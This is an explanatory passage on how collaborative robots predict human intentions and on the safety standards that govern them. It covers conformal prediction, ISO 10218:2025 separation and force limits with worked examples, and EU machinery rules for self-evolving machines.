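The people in the recordings couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the model assumes that people don't. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up this kind of prediction with specialised hardware.

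Other recent systems do model the person's reaction. *AToM* (2025) describes a robot that estimates what the person expects it to do. In doorway tests, a robot using a different prediction method collided with the person in 7 of 15 rounds, when the person walked fast or meant to go first. A robot using a second alternative method was too cautious because it predicted that people would push straight ahead. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) presents a robot that judges from how someone moves whether they are aware of the danger. If they seem unaware, it doesn't assume they will get out of the way.

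### When the right goal is not on the list

A person's goal may be missing from the robot's list of possible goals, as with the unknown destination. The same problem arises when a worker is building a wheelbarrow and the list contains only two kinds of cart.

Suppose each of the worker's first four actions has a 5% probability if the worker is building a cart with a body and a 2% probability if the cart is flat. Bayes' rule then makes the robot about 98% sure that the cart has a body. But a worker building that cart would take those four actions only about six times in a million. The robot's belief shows which listed goal fits best, so the robot must separately check whether any of them fits well. Lowering β is one such check, because it compares the best explanation with the possibility that the model explains very little.

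*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) considers the same problem when a person corrects a robot by pushing it. For example, someone may push the arm away because it is too close to them, when the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The robot will then change the weight of some other feature that the push happened to affect. The proposed robot estimates how relevant a push is to the features it has, and learns less from a push that those features don't explain well. In a study with a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning, but it doesn't let the robot work out what the person wanted.

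*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to demonstrations and describes its main limit. A robot can often explain one correction fairly well with the wrong reason and treat whatever doesn't fit as the person's clumsiness. This happens more easily when the robot has more reasons to choose from. The robot may need many different corrections to rule out every single-reason explanation, and a person may not want to give that many near a moving arm.

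A method in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses a different sign. The robot starts with a range of possible weights, and each correction rules some out. If the right weights lie outside the range, the set of remaining weights shrinks towards its edge. For example, if the range is 0 to 10 and the person's corrections keep pointing higher, an estimate of 9.99 is a sign that the true weight may be above 10. The paper proves that the set shrinks this way, but in practice the robot has to decide how close to the edge an estimate must be to count as a sign.

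### Turning past errors into a margin

The probabilities a robot calculates may be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends checking them against how often the robot is right. Conformal prediction does this using past errors, without assuming that the model is accurate.

Suppose a robot has predicted a person's position 19 times, and the 18th smallest error was 40 cm. If the next case is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. There is therefore an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, that the person will be within 40 cm of the next predicted position.

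But the next case may differ from the earlier ones, because people move differently when the robot moves differently. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates how people would respond to it and calculates the circles from the errors in that simulation. It then plans again with the new circles and repeats the process. The resulting margins reflect the robot's effect on people, but their reliability depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

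A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to ask. Instead of an error in centimetres, it looks up the probability it had given to what the worker turned out to want. Suppose the 18th highest of 19 such probabilities was 25%. The robot then makes a set of all options with a probability of at least 25% for each new prediction, and the set should contain the right one 90% of the time. If the robot gives the wheel 85%, the set contains only the wheel, and the robot fetches it. If it gives the wheel 60%, the body 30% and the wrench 10%, the set contains two options, and the robot asks "wheel or body?"

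This rule is attractive because a designer can choose the error rate directly, but the 90% is an average over all cases. If the set contained one option in half of the cases, and all the mistakes fell in that half, the robot would be wrong 20% of the time when it acts without asking. Repeated changes to the robot's preference weights also make its old probabilities less comparable with its new ones. A goal that isn't on the list can never be in the set, so the robot's question should include "something else" as an answer.

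A 10% error rate may be acceptable for fetching a wheel, but it would be far too high for avoiding a worker's hand.

### Protection that doesn't depend on a guess

Industrial robots have safety functions that work whatever the person intends. The main international standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committees, describes the changes.

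The most basic function is the protective stop, which halts dangerous movement when a device such as a scanner detects someone where they shouldn't be. The standard also requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 25 cm per second. By default, the protective stop must meet a reliability level called PL d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for the emergency stop is one level lower.

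Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving near a person as long as it could stop before they touched. The required distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm. The braking distance in the table follows from these values and the added assumption that the arm slows at a constant rate.

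| Term | What it allows for | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | The person approaches at 0.8 m/s while the robot reacts (0.08 s) and stops (0.15 s) | 18.4 cm |
| v_r × T_r | The robot moves at 0.3 m/s before it starts to brake | 2.4 cm |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 2.3 cm |
| C | How far a hand can get in before the sensor detects it | 8.0 cm |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 4.0 cm |

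The total is about 35 cm, and more than half of it comes from the person's movement. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, a speed safety engineers commonly assume, the total rises to 53 cm.

The robot doesn't have to stop as soon as someone comes closer than 35 cm. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same rule to calculate the highest safe speed at the current distance. With the values above and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the arm could move towards the person at these speeds:

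| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.52 m/s |
| 35 cm | 0.30 m/s |
| 25 cm | 0.13 m/s |
| 18 cm | 0 m/s |

An arm that has to stop 18 cm from a person can't hand them a screwdriver. Handovers and shared carrying need the other main form of protection, power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits how hard it can be.

The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot only pushes it or traps it, for example against a bench. A force limit can be turned into a speed limit by treating the contact as a spring:

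v = F ÷ √(k × m), where m = 1 ÷ (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If F is 100 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre, m_r is 4 kg and m_h is 1 kg (all invented values), the highest speed is 0.5 metres per second. Padding that made the contact a quarter as stiff would double that speed.

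Pressure needs its own limit, because 100 newtons from a padded arm is very different from 100 newtons from the tip of a screwdriver.

### What the rules require in December 2026

ISO 10218:2025 applies the term "collaborative" to applications and tasks, although engineers often use it for robots that are light and have rounded edges. A safety assessment therefore has to consider the tool, the part and the workplace as well as the arm. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, also point out that the standard now covers foreseeable misuse. The new edition incorporates an earlier specification for collaborative robots, including the separation formula and the limits on force and pressure. It has lighter requirements for very weak robots, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a test of a robot's maximum force among the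 additions.

Following the standard is one way to show that a robot complies with European law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the standard this status on 7 September 2026, but only under the Machinery Directive. That directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it and the list that contains the robot standard lapses.

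Manufacturers will then need a new list of standards. Draft minutes of the EU's machinery expert group show that the first list had not been published by April (MEG, 2026). If the robot standard is not on a published list in January, manufacturers can still follow the standard, but authorities will no longer presume that a robot built to it meets the law.

The Regulation has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour:

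- the manufacturer has to assess how the machine's behaviour may foreseeably change after it goes on sale
- neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning
- the machine has to stay within its defined task and movement space
- people must be able to correct it at any time
- where relevant, it has to communicate what it is going to do and why

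The second rule is probably the most important for a robot that learns preferences. The robot could learn that a worker wants the wheels before the body. It could also learn that the worker likes tools to arrive quickly, but it could deliver them only as fast as the manufacturer had already shown to be safe. Because of the last rule, legible movement could help meet the law as well as save time.

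An independent body has to assess any machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. A program that uses its predictions to decide when the arm must stop performs a safety function, but the requirement probably would not apply to one that only predicts which part to fetch. It is less clear whether a neural network that never changes after it goes on sale counts as self-evolving.

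*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, exempts machinery from most of the direct requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with risks at work, explains that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

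The July law also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component doesn't have a safety function if its only purpose is convenience or assistance, which seems to describe most programs that predict preferences. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. If a wrong prediction can send a robot's arm into someone's path and nothing else would stop the arm, the program could count as a safety component even though it was designed only to save time.

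### Robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to most of the places where a robot might set out breakfast. According to ISO (2025), the part on complete robot installations excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can use. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, it also excludes the hazards from the platform's movement, so it would cover only part of the danger from a wheeled robot that carries boxes in a factory. ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, first published in 2014.

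Standards for humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that a guide had reviewed five planned ISO documents on humanoid and legged robot safety, none of which ISO had published. Legged robots need their own rules because stopping one can be dangerous. A walking robot may fall on someone if its motors lose power, while an arm bolted to a bench stays in place.

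China is moving faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that aims for at least 100 standards by 2028, covering safety, testing and ethics. The number of standards doesn't show how strict they will be. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

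### Could a prediction shorten the required distance?

In the example with the small arm, 18 of the 35 cm allowed for the person moving toward the robot. If it were certain that the worker would keep both hands on the bolt, the robot could work at full speed 17 cm away. In a crowded workspace, this could prevent many stops, and people might find the robot less hesitant.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues argue that ordinary separation monitoring stops robots unnecessarily because it assumes that people move at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would remain during the robot's worst-case stop. One version followed the planned path with a mean error 63% smaller than another's, but that comparison doesn't show how much time the method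 saves over ordinary monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes using records of where workers stand to set the protective zones. This could fit the zones to normal work, but somebody who trips or reaches for a falling part may end up somewhere they have never stood before.

Parma and colleagues' prediction covers only the short time the robot needs to stop, and it starts from how the person is already moving. A prediction of intention is much less certain, because a worker can suddenly change their mind. Suppose the robot's prediction is wrong when the gap is 17 cm, and the worker lets go of the bolt and reaches towards the arm at 0.8 metres per second. The hand can travel 18 cm before the arm stops, which is more than the gap.

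It would also be very hard to prove that such errors are rare enough. Suppose a worker reaches past the robot once a minute. To cause less than one dangerous error in a million hours, the predictor would have to misjudge fewer than one reach in 60 million. The comparison with PL d is rough, because PL d covers failures of the control system, not mistaken forecasts. But Fisac and colleagues' planner allows a 1% chance of a collision at each point on its path, which is a far higher level of risk.

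A robot can't rely on its own uncertainty estimates to catch these cases either. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) explains that the uncertainty a network predicts for a person's pose doesn't capture unfamiliar inputs, so systems intended for certification add a separate detector for them. Researchers also usually test motion predictors on precise recordings from motion-capture studios. A workshop robot would have to estimate the person's pose from its own sensors, and those estimates contain errors that the tests leave out.

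For now, the case against shortening the distance is stronger. But a robot can use its predictions to keep further away than the formula requires or to take a route the worker is unlikely to cross. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* gives a reason to do this early, since a safety system that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly. When the prediction is right, the separation monitor rarely has to slow the robot. The monitor still slows or stops the arm if the prediction is wrong, and the worker loses a few seconds.
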